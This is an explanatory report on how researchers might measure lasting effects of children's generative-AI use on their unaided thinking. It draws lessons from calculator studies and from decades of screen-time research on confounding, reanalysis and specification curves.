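# Research designs for measuring long-term effects of AI use on developing cognition

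## What is meant by a lasting effect of AI use on a developing mind?

Children and teenagers now use generative AI systems such as ChatGPT to write text, explain ideas and solve problems while they are still learning to reason, to question what they read and to work alone. Researchers who study the long-term effects want to know whether this use changes what young people can do later without AI. A lasting effect, in this sense, is a difference in unaided ability that remains well after the AI use that caused it.

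There is little evidence on children. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers on cognitive harms from digital technology. Only 21 dealt with AI, and those were almost exclusively about adults and university students. The Society for Research in Child Development's policy brief *The Child Development Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* also reports that research on young people is limited and that most of the worry rests on studies of adults and college students.

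### Homework, exams and general ability

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used the records of 26,811 Chinese secondary students to estimate the average effects of doing homework with a chatbot. After six months, homework scores were 18 percent higher and an assignment that used to take 64 minutes took 45, but scores on the monthly closed-book exam were 20 percent lower.

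*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a randomized trial of nearly a thousand high-school students, some of whom practised mathematics with OpenAI's GPT-4. Students with a plain chat interface earned grades 48 percent higher during practice than students without the tool. After they lost access, they did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it.

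The ninth-grader's homework score measures assisted performance, or how well the work gets done while AI is available. The score reflects both her work and the chatbot's, and a teacher cannot tell from it how much is hers. The monthly exam is an unassisted test of what her teachers have just covered. A bad result means she did not learn, say, that month's chemistry.

General abilities differ from knowledge of a particular subject. They include following a long argument, solving an unfamiliar kind of problem, and noticing that a confident claim has no support, and they develop over years and across subjects. Strömberg and colleagues measure general skills with high school and college entrance exams, which are a reasonable but imperfect proxy because they also reward knowing the syllabus. Harm to general abilities would be more worrying than gaps in subject knowledge. A student can probably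 relearn a month of chemistry fairly quickly, but if years of outsourced homework left her worse at reasoning, that would affect everything she studied afterwards.

Psychologists made these distinctions long before chatbots. In *Learning versus performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reserve the word learning for relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer, meaning the use of a skill in new settings. They use performance for what a teacher can observe during instruction, and call it an often unreliable index of learning. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) noted that some changes appear only while a person works with a computer tool, while others are more general and last longer. Perkins (1993) restated this as the difference between effects *with* a technology and effects *of* it. Scores on homework done with AI show effects with AI, while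 an exam taken without it shows effects of AI. A single exam soon after the AI use can't show whether those effects last, because a student who has just lost a tool may be out of practice at working alone and recover within a month.

### Offloading, and skills that never form

The usual name for what the ninth-grader does is cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) gives the standard definition, which is the use of physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Its examples are harmless, such as tilting the head to make out a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone.

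Children start offloading mental work early. Aizza (2026), in *Technology can change the way children think*, describes children of 4 or 5 who turn an object by hand instead of imagining the rotation, and reports that children use such strategies selectively by about 10 to 12. Offloading has both benefits and costs at these ages. Children as young as 5 study information less, and are more likely to forget it, when they know it will still be available later.

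According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), whether offloading is a problem depends on what the learner hands over. The paper uses the term "answer offloading" for handing over the work that was meant to build the learner's skill. A spelling checker is a convenience in a history essay but defeats the purpose of a spelling exercise. The same holds for a general-purpose chatbot, except that it can take over nearly any part of nearly any assignment.

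Adults who offload tasks to AI can lose skills they already have. Medicine has the clearest vocabulary for this, because hospitals have been adopting AI for diagnosis, which has raised concerns about doctors' skills. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguishes deskilling, in which doctors lose a skill they had, from never-skilling, in which they never develop it. He also describes mis-skilling, in which a doctor absorbs the AI's errors. Natali and colleagues (2025) distinguish deskilling from "upskilling inhibition", which is nearly the same as never-skilling and which they expect especially among trainees.

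*Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), a commentary by the leader of the task force on AI and education at Brookings, an American policy institute, proposes the term "cognitive stunting" for children, by analogy with those whose growth falls short because they lack nutrients. It argues that "offloading" is the wrong word because schoolchildren who let AI do their thinking tasks are still learning those skills, not setting aside ones they already have. It also rejects "decline", which describes old age.

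When an adult's skill declines from disuse, the adult scores lower than before. A child who is missing out on practice will usually still improve from year to year, but more slowly, so testing that child alone before and after won't reveal the slowdown. Researchers have to compare the child's growth with that of other children. Pediatricians do this with height by plotting each child against norms for the child's age, and they treat a low reading as a reason to look further, not as a diagnosis. The Brookings commentary asks whether existing tests, such as the age-normed NIH Toolbox from the US National Institutes of Health, could be used the same way for thinking.

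The word "stunting" suggests that missed thinking practice can have lifelong consequences, as physical stunting can, but nobody knows whether it does. Also, a growth chart works only if its norms come from children who grew up without the problem. Around 80 percent of the Chinese students reported using generative AI by June 2025, and norms drawn from such a population would make any general slowdown look normal.

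### Three hypotheses

People who expect harm say that AI replaces the effort that builds ability. The OECD's *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026) says that when AI removes "productive struggle", students finish faster and get better immediate results, but may consolidate less of what they learn, and their stamina and sustained attention can suffer. Hamsa Bastani, who co-led the mathematics trial, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* that people who lean on the tool as a crutch "won't actually build those fundamental skills". Dependence may also reinforce itself, since participants told the Brookings task force that good grades and saved time encourage more use.

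The hypothesis that outsourcing work to AI harms children's cognitive development predicts that children who did so will score lower on an unassisted test years later than otherwise similar children. It also predicts that the gap will be wider the longer they outsourced their work, because later skills build on earlier ones. The mild version of the hypothesis is that AI delays children, who catch up once they stop outsourcing and start practising, while the severe version is that AI stunts them, so that they never catch up.

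Optimists answer that well-designed AI gives most children practice and feedback they would not otherwise get. Google, which sells such tools, makes this case in *Our latest commitments in AI and learning*. It reports that students who had short sessions with LearnLM, its teaching model, supervised by experienced teachers, were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve novel problems on the next topics than students who had human tutors alone. Optimists predict that children tutored with AI will also score higher on the later test if the early gains feed further learning. But the gains may shrink after the tutoring ends, a pattern that education researchers call fadeout.

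The trial by Bastani and colleagues supports only part of this. Another group in the trial used an AI tutor designed to safeguard learning. Their practice grades rose by 127 percent, far more than with the plain chatbot, but on the later exam the safeguards mostly prevented the loss seen with the plain chatbot. In this trial, good design made AI much less harmful, but the results don't show that it built ability.

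A less worried view is that AI changes which abilities develop without causing an overall loss. Cecutti, Chemero and Lee made this argument about digital technology in *Technology may change cognition without necessarily harming it* (2021), before chatbots arrived. Chemero told the University of Cincinnati (2021) that no scientific evidence showed smartphones harming people's biological cognitive abilities, and that the technology seems instead to change how people use them. In an article for general readers, Cecutti and Lee add that people who no longer have to remember appointments can use that mental capacity for other tasks. The philosopher Andy Clark applies a similar argument to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he writes that building "hybrid thinking systems" out of brains and outside resources is basic human nature. Supporters of this view often cite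 writing as a precedent, since Plato condemned it for letting people offload mental work (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026), yet few people now think that literacy diminished the human mind.

If that is right, testing AI users without AI years later should show uneven results. They would do worse at whatever they had handed over to AI, perhaps drafting a paragraph from nothing, and as well or better at other skills. One exam cannot detect this pattern, because an exam covering only the handed-over skill would show a loss, while one that left it out would show no loss or a gain.

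The shift hypothesis is weakest on what happens to the freed capacity. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) points out that earlier tools took over discrete functions, whereas generative AI increasingly does the explaining, the weighing of alternatives and the recommending. Someone who no longer memorizes phone numbers can put that effort into judgment, but it is less clear where the effort goes when the tool supplies the judgment as well. A study testing the hypothesis should therefore record how children use the time they save, including whether the ninth-grader spends her 19 minutes per assignment on harder work or on her phone.

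One possible objection to testing children without AI is that they will have it at hand as adults. One answer is that generative AI makes mistakes, so its users need skills of their own to check its output. This justifies testing children without AI on the skills that checking requires, but it does not justify treating a decline in any skill that AI can take over as a loss.

These hypotheses are compatible, because the same chatbot could stunt the cognitive development of a child who copies from it and help a child who argues with it.

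### The causal question

"Does AI harm children's thinking?" has no answer until four things are fixed.

The meaning of a lasting effect depends partly on the kind of AI use. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, borrow a distinction from economics between augmentation, where AI works with the student (explaining a concept, commenting on a draft), and automation, where it does the work. The Brookings commentary separates "narrow" use, which teachers plan, from "wide" use, which is unsupervised conversation with general-purpose chatbots. A study that combines different kinds of use averages effects that may go in opposite directions.

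The effect also depends on age, because a 16-year-old who starts using AI has already practised writing for a decade and a 7-year-old has not. It also depends on what the child would use instead of AI. Google compared its AI sessions with human tutoring alone, while Contractor and Reyes compared ChatGPT with ordinary web search and Wikipedia. AI could easily help more than a textbook alone and less than a good tutor, and it may make no difference for a child who would otherwise copy from a friend.

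The timing of the measurement also matters, because a lasting effect must remain after AI use stops. Strömberg and colleagues count a student as an AI user from the month of first use onward, so most of their users were presumably still using it when they sat their exams. Their estimates describe the accumulated result of continuing use and do not show whether the losses would remain after a student stopped.

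A complete version of the question might be "How does using a general-purpose chatbot freely for written homework from age 11 to 14, instead of doing the same homework with books and web search, affect children's scores on an unassisted reasoning test at 17?"

### Counterfactuals, confounding and three kinds of study

The lasting effect of a chatbot on a child's cognition at 17 is the difference between the score the child gets after using it and the score the same child would have got without it. Nobody can observe the second score, called the counterfactual, because each child grows up only once. Every research design is a way to estimate it from other children's scores.

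Comparing heavy and light AI users can mislead because of confounding, which occurs when something else affects both AI use and the outcome. Suppose that AI has no effect, that struggling students average 50 points on a test, and that everyone else averages 70. If 60 percent of heavy AI users are struggling students, heavy users average 58. If 20 percent of light users are struggling students, light users average 66. The 8-point gap looks like damage from AI, but it exists only because weaker students use AI more. Confounding can also hide a real harm when ambitious students adopt AI first, because their strength raises the average of the heavy users.

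This is why surveys taken at a single moment are weak evidence of a lasting effect. In one such survey, by Gerlich (2025), heavier use of AI tools was associated with weaker critical thinking, most strongly among the youngest users. That is a fair reason to investigate, but as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes about this kind of evidence, it does not establish that anyone's skills declined.

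Researchers usually report the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average, so tests with different scales can be compared. Contractor and Reyes randomly allowed or forbade 210 undergraduates to use AI while studying a new topic, then tested them all without it. The group forbidden to use AI answered 56.3 percent of the questions correctly, and the AI group scored 6.3 percentage points higher, a difference of 0.25 SD. One SD on that test was therefore about 25 percentage points. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.25 SD moves a student from the middle to about the 60th percentile.

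The same loss looks bigger in standard deviations when scores are less spread out. The 20 percent exam loss in the Chinese data equals 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for education research. The figure is so large partly because Strömberg and colleagues average each student's marks over seven to nine subjects, which evens out the highs and lows and narrows the spread. Measured against the spread of marks in a single subject, the loss is about half as large.

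Studies of lasting effects come in three families, which differ in who or what decides which children use AI.

In a randomized trial, researchers assign children, classes or schools to conditions by lot, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. This is the best protection against confounding. But it is hard to keep children in their assigned conditions for years, especially when the comparison group can use a chatbot at home.

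In a natural experiment, outside circumstances, ideally unrelated to the outcome, determine which children have access to AI. For example, one district might block chatbots while its neighbour does not. Such a study can cover ordinary use by thousands of children over several years. Its conclusion depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, which the data can support but never prove.

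In a cohort study, children and their families decide whether and how the children use AI. Researchers follow the same people over time, recording exposure (the amount, kind and timing of AI use) and outcomes. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which tracks more than 10,000 adolescents, is an existing cohort study. Cohort studies can run for decades and show whether heavy AI use came before or after weak scores. They remain open to confounding, because questionnaires may not capture why one child turned to AI and another did not.

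## What did calculator research show about skills handed to a tool?

Pocket calculators reached classrooms in the 1970s, and over the following decades critics made the same charges against them that people now make against chatbots. Ruthven (2009), in *Towards a calculator-aware number curriculum*, recounts warnings of dependence, "mindless button pushing" and a shift in mathematics lessons from methods to answers. Researchers tested these charges much as one would for AI, by giving calculators to some pupils but not others and comparing what the two groups could do.

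### Scores with the calculator and without it

Most of the evidence comes from two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies into average effects. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled 79 studies and Ellington (2003) pooled 54 later ones. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018) compared the two in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, a review for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that assesses evidence on teaching. In a typical study, one or more classes used calculators in their mathematics lessons, other classes did not, and all of them took a test before and after. Some researchers let the calculator classes use calculators on the final test, and others did not.

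| Outcome (effect in SD) | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation, calculator allowed in the test | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Calculation, no calculator in the test | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Problem solving | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | 0.19 | 0.20 |

With a calculator in the test, an effect of 0.64 SD would move an average pupil to about the 74th percentile. Without one, the same pupil would reach about the 56th percentile on Hembree and Dessart's figures and stay at about the 50th on Ellington's. So most of the apparent gain in arithmetic came from using the calculator during the test. Researchers who tested pupils only with calculators would have credited the whole gain to better arithmetic skills.

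Subtracting one row from the other gives only a rough estimate of the calculator's own contribution, because the rows come from different sets of studies. A study of AI can avoid this problem by testing the same children with and without the chatbot.

Hodgen and colleagues conclude that calculators do not in general hinder arithmetic, and they rate the evidence as strong. That seems right on average, but Ellington's results varied more than she could explain, so a mean near zero may combine gains with losses. Also, 22 of her 54 studies concerned graphing calculators, and those studies provide little evidence about children who are still learning their times tables.

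### Age and prior skill

Hembree (1984), *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, the dissertation behind the 1986 paper, reported that using calculators alongside traditional teaching improved the average student's pencil-and-paper skills in every grade except Grade 4, when American children are 9 or 10. Sustained calculator use in that grade appeared to damage those skills by 0.15 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 44th.

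This result comes from only seven studies. Hembree sorted 529 effects by grade, ability and type of test, and with that many comparisons a negative result in one grade could appear by chance. There is a plausible mechanism, though, because many children this age are still practising written multiplication and division, and using a calculator replaces that practice.

Cavanagh (2008), in *Use of Calculators*, reports a study of elementary pupils by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz, who found that calculators made no difference to children with a solid grasp of multiplication and hurt those who struggled with it. In Hembree and Dessart's data, low attainers who had used calculators also did slightly worse without them, by 0.11 SD, although that difference was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, the effect depends on whether the child already has the skill when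 the tool is introduced, and age is only a rough stand-in for that. An AI study that records only age would put a secure 10-year-old writer and a struggling one in the same group, and their opposite results could cancel out.

The effect of calculator use may also be nonlinear. Hodgen and colleagues cite the Leverhulme Numeracy Research Programme, a five-year study of English primary pupils, in which attainment was highest among children with moderate access to calculators and lower among those who rarely had access or had it on most days. Confounding could produce this pattern, since teachers may give calculators to children who are struggling. But if the curve is real, a researcher who fits a straight line to hours of use and test scores could find no relationship.

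### Weeks of use, tested at once

Many of the early studies were small and short. One, by David Keller Dean, randomly divided 137 fourth-graders in seven classes among three conditions. Two classes used calculators for all computation, three used them only to check answers they had already worked out, and two had none. The lessons covered one six-week unit on multiplication.

Distinguishing between computing with a calculator and checking with one was a good idea, and AI researchers would benefit from copying it, because a child who asks a chatbot to check her paragraph has still written it herself. But with only two or three classes per condition, it is hard to separate the calculator's effect from that of a good teacher. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, a 1980 review of 34 early studies, listed teacher effects, the way researchers formed groups, and contamination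 between groups among the common faults.

A six-week study also cannot show the effects of six years of calculator use. Most of the studies in Ellington's meta-analysis tested pupils immediately after the lessons. According to Hodgen and colleagues, too few gave a delayed test or checked whether skills carried over to other subjects to support a conclusion. Three decades of calculator research established fairly well what pupils could do without a calculator just after a period of using one, but provided almost no evidence about lasting effects.

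### A curriculum built around the calculator

The main exception to these short studies is the Calculator-Aware Number project, which ran in four clusters of primary schools in England and Wales in the late 1980s. Its designers assumed that every child would always have a calculator, and they let children decide when to use it. Teachers stopped teaching the standard written methods, such as column multiplication. They emphasized mental calculation instead and encouraged children to share and compare their own methods.

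Ruthven describes one type of exercise for pupils who still added 10 by counting up in ones. They watched a calculator add 10 to various numbers, then predicted its answers, and finally tried to beat someone using the calculator.

Bierhoff (1996) objected to exercises in which children used calculators to extend patterns like 91, 81, 71, saying that a pupil contributes hardly more to the answer than if the teacher had dictated it. Ruthven replies that the pupil has to work out which operation to program the calculator to repeat. Each description could be true of some children in the same classroom, which is a reason to record what children do with a tool as well as how long they have it.

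Early comparisons favoured the project's pupils, but favoured the second cohort less than the first. The tests left out the written methods that other schools had spent much of their time on, and the project team warned that it could not equate conditions in the two sets of schools.

Ruthven and two colleagues later studied a cohort that entered the schools after the project's special support had ended. They matched these schools with others that had never taken part, and compared pupils' national assessment results at ages 7 and 11, taking account of each pupil's general attainment. At 7, pupils in the former project schools were more likely to do very well in mathematics and also more likely to do very badly, a pattern that a comparison of averages alone could have missed. Teachers' comments suggested that this happened because open-ended investigation stretched the successful children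 and left the weaker ones with less systematic help.

By age 11 the gap had closed, and Ruthven found no substantial difference on the national tests or on special tests of number concepts. The pupils did differ in how they calculated. Ruthven's research assistant, Di Chaplin, interviewed a sample of them about a set of number problems. In the former project schools, 38 percent solved every problem in their heads, against 19 percent in the comparison schools. When asked for the cost of five 19p stamps, 55 percent of the project-school pupils used an efficient mental shortcut, such as five twenties minus five, against 22 percent of the comparison pupils.

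Hodgen and colleagues say these pupils understood arithmetic better and were more fluent in it. Ruthven reports only equal attainment at 11, with more and better mental calculation. Ruthven's narrower account is safer, partly because the stamps comparison involved only 56 children.

It is also hard to say how much of the difference came from calculators. Schools were not randomly assigned to the project, and those willing to give up column arithmetic may already have had teachers who were keen on mental methods. Matching on recorded characteristics does not remove that difference. The project changed several things at once, and Ruthven thinks the calculator was more a catalyst than the main cause. Then a new national curriculum brought written methods back into the former project schools, and teachers sometimes barred calculators, so these pupils did not experience the full programme. The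 study was also not strictly a test of lasting effects, because the children were still at the same schools when Ruthven's team tested them.

Even so, the pattern fits the view that technology changes which abilities develop without lowering the total. Importantly, someone in these schools had planned what the children would practise instead.

### Taking the calculator away

England later did the opposite, when the government announced that it would ban calculators from the national mathematics tests for 11-year-olds from 2014. According to BBC News' *Government bans calculators from primary maths tests*, the education minister Elizabeth Truss argued that over-reliance on calculators deprived children of a rigorous grounding in mental and written arithmetic. The ban looks like an ideal natural experiment on removing a tool, because it was sudden, imposed on schools, and made in a country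 with national test data on every cohort.

Nobody appears to have evaluated the effects of the calculator ban. The government press release *90,000 more pupils leaving primary with maths and literacy skills* (2015) celebrated better results than in 2010 and noted that they came after the ban. But the results also came after higher minimum standards for schools and a new test of spelling, punctuation and grammar, and the headline figure combined mathematics with reading and writing. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* uses general evidence on calculators, not a study of the ban, to assess whether ministers were right.

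The closest thing to an evaluation came from the National Foundation for Educational Research, an English research body with its own mathematics test for 9- and 10-year-olds. Stacey (2014), in *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn’t add up*, compared pupils who took the test without a calculator with pupils of equivalent ability who had taken it with one two years earlier. The group without calculators scored slightly higher on average and did significantly worse on only two of the 30 questions. Stacey concludes that the fear of over-dependence on calculators is largely unfounded.

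That is a fair comment on how much these children needed a calculator in one sitting, but it does not show how years of calculator use, or a ban, affect children's arithmetic. Teachers may also have begun preparing pupils for the ban before the later group took the test, which would have helped that group.

The ban would have been hard to evaluate properly because it reached all of England at the same time, leaving no English pupils for comparison. Researchers would have needed children elsewhere, perhaps in another part of the United Kingdom, who took the same test as English pupils before and after the ban. Comparing countries at a single moment does not help much. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact pointed out in *Will banning calculators raise maths performance?* that Hong Kong restricts calculators and ranks third in the international PISA tests. But Hungary and Slovenia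 also restrict them and rank 29th and 20th, behind New Zealand, which is permissive and ranks 13th.

The other difficulty is that the ban applied to exams and may not have changed what pupils did in lessons. Tes' *Pupils plus calculators equal big nothing* (1998) reported that when England had introduced a special calculator paper the previous summer, most 11-year-olds ignored the calculator and worked with pencil and paper. If children hardly used calculators when they were allowed to, a ban would change little, and a null result would not show whether calculators help or harm. Likewise, a school's chatbot ban is not a reliable measure of its pupils' chatbot use.

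### How far the analogy goes

A calculator leaves much of the thinking to the child, which weakens it as the precedent people cite when they want to be calm about chatbots.

Ruthven and Chaplin also asked pupils from the follow-up study how many 42-seat coaches 313 people would need for a trip, and how many places would be spare. About 60 percent used a calculator, most often to divide 313 by 42, which gives 7.452380952. One girl thought the long decimal was a keying error, tried again, and then divided 42 by 313. A boy answered seven coaches and, because of the "point four", four spare places. Others multiplied 42 by 7, got 294, and answered seven coaches with 19 places to spare, although 19 people would have had no seat. Joanne solved the problem by trying 12 coaches, then 10, then 8, and working out that eight coaches leave 23 places over.

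The calculator did every sum correctly, but the children still had to choose the sum and make sense of the result, and they went wrong at those steps. A child who types the same problem into a chatbot gets the answer, eight coaches and 23 places, with an explanation. The near-zero averages in the meta-analyses therefore describe pupils who lost practice at one step of a task while continuing to practise the others. They don't show what happens when a child hands over all the steps, in history and English as well as mathematics.

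In the calculator studies, teachers also usually decided when students used calculators, and Hembree's favourable summary is explicitly about calculators used together with traditional instruction. Much chatbot use happens during homework, when no teacher can see whether the child asked for a hint or a finished essay. A teacher could keep calculators away from a comparison class for six weeks, at least during lessons, but this is much harder with a chatbot on a child's phone.

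A calculator also does the same thing in the last year of a study as in the first, and it is right unless the child presses a wrong key. Chatbots change within months and are sometimes wrong in convincing ways. Children who start using them at 11 will have used several generations of the technology by 14, and researchers have to ask whether those children learn to doubt the answers, a question that hardly arose with calculators.

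Early results also suggest that AI and calculators differ in their effects. The largest average loss in the calculator literature is 0.15 SD, in fourth grade. Strömberg and colleagues estimate exam losses several times larger for Chinese students using AI for homework, even measured against the spread of marks in a single subject. Their study was not randomized, but in Bastani and colleagues' randomized trial, the plain-chatbot group also did clearly worse once the tool was gone, whereas pupils taught with calculators on average did not.

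One reasonable reading of both sets of results is that calculators were harmless because teachers built lessons around them, and that the same is possible with AI, since Bastani's safeguarded tutor prevented most of the loss. This reading applies to children whose AI use an adult has designed, so a study testing it has to record which children those are.

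## What did decades of screen-time research learn about its own methods?

Children use chatbots now much more like television and phones than like calculators. Teachers mostly decided when children used calculators, but children watched television at home for as long as their parents let them, and later carried phones everywhere. Researchers could rarely assign screen use at random for years at a time, so most of the evidence on lasting effects comes from surveys of families who chose their own screen use. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these surveys, sometimes from the same data.

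### One claim, reanalysed for 17 years

*Early television exposure and subsequent attentional problems in children* (Christakis et al., 2004) used data on about 1,300 children from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a long-running US survey. It compared mothers' reports of how much television the children watched at ages 1 and 3 with the children's hyperactivity scores at age 7. The researchers classified the 10 percent of children who scored at least 1.2 SD above the mean as having attentional problems. Each extra daily hour of television at either age was associated with 1.09 times the odds of attentional problems.

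The effect is small. If 10 percent of children have attentional problems, one more hour of viewing a day would raise the figure to about 10.8 percent, and three more hours to about 12.6 percent. Christakis and colleagues still suggested that efforts to limit early viewing might be warranted, and the popular media repeated the claim for years.

Foster and Watkins (2010), in *The value of reanalysis*, reanalyzed the same survey data. Christakis and colleagues had assumed that every extra hour of viewing raised the odds of attention problems by the same proportion. When Foster and Watkins dropped this assumption, they found a link, if any, only at very high levels of viewing. Even that link disappeared when they also controlled for family income and the mother's academic achievement. A plausible explanation is that poorer households had the television on more, and that their children had more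 attention problems for other reasons.

McBee, Brand and Dixon (2021), in *Challenging the Link Between Early Childhood Television Exposure and Later Attention Problems*, ran 848 analyses of the survey, which covered 2,108 children. In this approach, called multiverse analysis, researchers list the choices they could reasonably have made, run the combinations, and see how often the finding holds. A statistically significant link appeared in 166 analyses (19.6 percent), most of which depended on questionable choices.

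An earlier conference version by Brand, Dixon and McBee (2019) shows more clearly which choices mattered. One was the cut-off score for classifying a child as having attention problems. Theory doesn't fix that score, so they tried values from 110 to 130 on the survey's scale. The link with television was significant only at 123 and 124. Christakis and colleagues had used about 120, so this replication didn't reproduce their finding even at their own cut-off. Only about 130 children scored above the cut-off, so moving it by a point or two reclassifies a few of them, which can be enough to change whether a borderline result is significant.

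The other choice was whether to score boys and girls separately. Brand and colleagues ran 40 analyses that kept the full range of attention scores. Most used propensity scores, which make heavy and light viewers resemble each other on recorded characteristics. Four of the 40 supported a harmful effect, and all four used attention scores that had not been standardized within each sex. Boys tend to score higher on hyperactivity, so a difference in the share of boys between viewing groups can look like an effect of television.

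A difficult temperament in early childhood also predicted how much television a child watched, about as strongly as parents' education did. Parents may switch on the television to calm a restless toddler, and restless toddlers are more likely to be inattentive at age 7 even if television has no effect on them.

The raw count of 166 significant results in 848 analyses means little. If television had no effect, only about 42 (5 percent) should be significant by chance, but the analyses reuse the same children, so one chance pattern in the data can show up in dozens of them. A better argument against an effect is that the positive results cluster around analytic choices that are hard to defend. Dixon told the Association for Psychological Science, in its article *Toddler TV Time Not to Blame for Attention Problems*, that there was "still no evidence that TV, by itself, causes ADHD". The 2019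 abstract went further and concluded that early television has no real effect on later attention. The analyses support only the 2021 paper's narrower conclusion that these data do not provide compelling evidence of harm, because one survey with rough measures could easily miss a modest effect.

Other data do sometimes link early television to later behavior problems. In a Japanese cohort, *Early Television Exposure and Children's Behavioral and Social Outcomes* reports more hyperactivity and inattention among children who had watched more television at 18 months, but not at 30 months. Children may be more sensitive to television at the earlier age. The child's temperament could again be the explanation, since the analysis adjusted for possible confounders but cannot have adjusted for everything that leads a parent to turn on the television.

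### Running every defensible analysis

Orben and Przybylski (2019) used specification-curve analysis, a close relative of multiverse analysis, to study teenagers' technology use and well-being. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson had introduced the method by re-examining a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the storm data, few of which gave a significant result.

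*Improving Transparency*, a chapter of Orben's doctoral thesis, describes the 2019 study in detail. The study uses three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in total: Monitoring the Future and the Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey in the United States, and the Millennium Cohort Study in Britain.

Orben first listed the choices in the analysis, which were how to measure well-being, how to measure technology use, and whether to include control variables such as household income. The Youth Risk survey has five questions on mental health and suicidal thoughts, which a researcher can combine in 31 ways. There are two ways to score each combination, three measures of technology use (electronic devices, television, or the average of the two), and the choice of whether to include controls. Multiplying 31 by 2, 3 and 2 gives 372 specifications. The British survey has many more questions, so the same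 calculation gives 603,979,752. Orben ran 20,004 of those, including specifications that used earlier researchers' scales and a random selection of other combinations.

The second step is to run a regression for each specification and record the standardized coefficient, which is how many standard deviations well-being changes when technology use rises by one standard deviation. Orben then ranks the coefficients from most negative to most positive and plots them as a curve. A grid underneath marks the analytical choices used for each point, so a reader can see which choices raise or lower the result.

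The third step tests whether the whole curve could be a product of chance. Orben altered the data so that technology use and well-being had no relationship, then drew a random sample from the altered data and computed a new curve, repeating this 500 times. In all three surveys, none of the 500 curves had a median as large as the real curve's.

The association between technology use and well-being was tiny but not zero. The median coefficient was −0.035 in the Youth Risk survey, −0.005 in Monitoring the Future and −0.032 in the British study. With a coefficient of −0.035, a teenager at the 50th percentile of well-being would drop to between the 48th and 49th if her technology use rose by one standard deviation. Technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being.

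The British results also show how much depended on the choices:

| Specifications included (Millennium Cohort Study) | Median coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| All | −0.032 |
| Without control variables | −0.068 |
| With control variables | −0.005 |
| Adolescents rated their own well-being | −0.046 |
| Caregivers rated the adolescent's well-being | about 0 |
| Hours of social media | −0.056 |
| Hours of television | −0.043 |
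| Hours of electronic games | 0.013 |

The gap between adolescents' and caregivers' ratings illustrates a general risk in surveys. When the same teenager reports both her screen time and her mood, a bad week may affect both answers and create a correlation. Adding controls made an even bigger difference, but removing confounding may not explain all of it. The median analysis with controls had 6,566 participants, compared with 11,018 without, because Orben dropped anyone with a missing answer, and families who skip questions may differ from those who don't.

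Orben added a fourth step, running the same curves for other variables to give the coefficients some scale. In the British data, wearing glasses had a more negative association with well-being than technology use did. In the Youth Risk survey, eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association as technology use, and being bullied had one more than four times as negative. The potato comparison, which became famous, is a fair guide to how small the technology correlation is, but the two correlations can have quite different causes, so it doesn't show that potatoes and social media are equally harmless.

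### The objections

Critics did not accept that the specification curve had settled the matter. According to Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Twenge and colleagues ran their own specification curves on the same surveys in 2022 and reached the opposite conclusion. They analysed social media separately from other screens, and girls separately from boys, and found a substantial negative association for girls. Both sides used the same method and disagreed only about which specifications to include.

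Part of the disagreement concerns control variables. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* (2020) objects that several studies controlled for things that may themselves be results of technology use, such as attitudes to school. If late nights on a phone make a girl dislike school, and disliking school makes her unhappy, then comparing only girls with the same attitude to school removes that part of the harm from the estimate. Orben's controls for the British data included negative attitudes towards school and closeness to parents. Controlling for such variables risks hiding an effect, but omitting them risks confounding, and running the analysis both ways doesn't show which version is right.

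*Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (Twenge, Blake and colleagues, 2020) argued that a linear correlation obscures a pattern in Orben and Przybylski's time-diary data. A simple graph of those data showed twice as many depressed teenagers among heavy users of social media as among light users.

A doubled risk and a weak correlation can describe the same data. If 10 percent of teenagers are heavy screen users, and depression affects 20 percent of them and 10 percent of other teenagers, then heavy users have double the risk. Yet the correlation is only about 0.1, and heavy use explains less than 1 percent of the variation in depression, because most depressed teenagers are not heavy users. A reader who sees only one of these figures will probably misjudge the size of the problem, and neither figure shows what causes what.

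The shape of the relationship between use and harm also matters. *Information Technology Use and Cyberbullying Behavior in South Thailand* contrasts two hypotheses that Przybylski and Weinstein had earlier compared. Under the displacement hypothesis, screens do harm by taking time from better activities, so harm rises steadily with use. Under the "Goldilocks" hypothesis, moderate use is harmless or helpful and only heavy use does damage. Several large samples fit the second pattern, with non-users slightly worse off than teenagers who use technology for about an hour a day. The English calculator data had a similar peak at moderate use.

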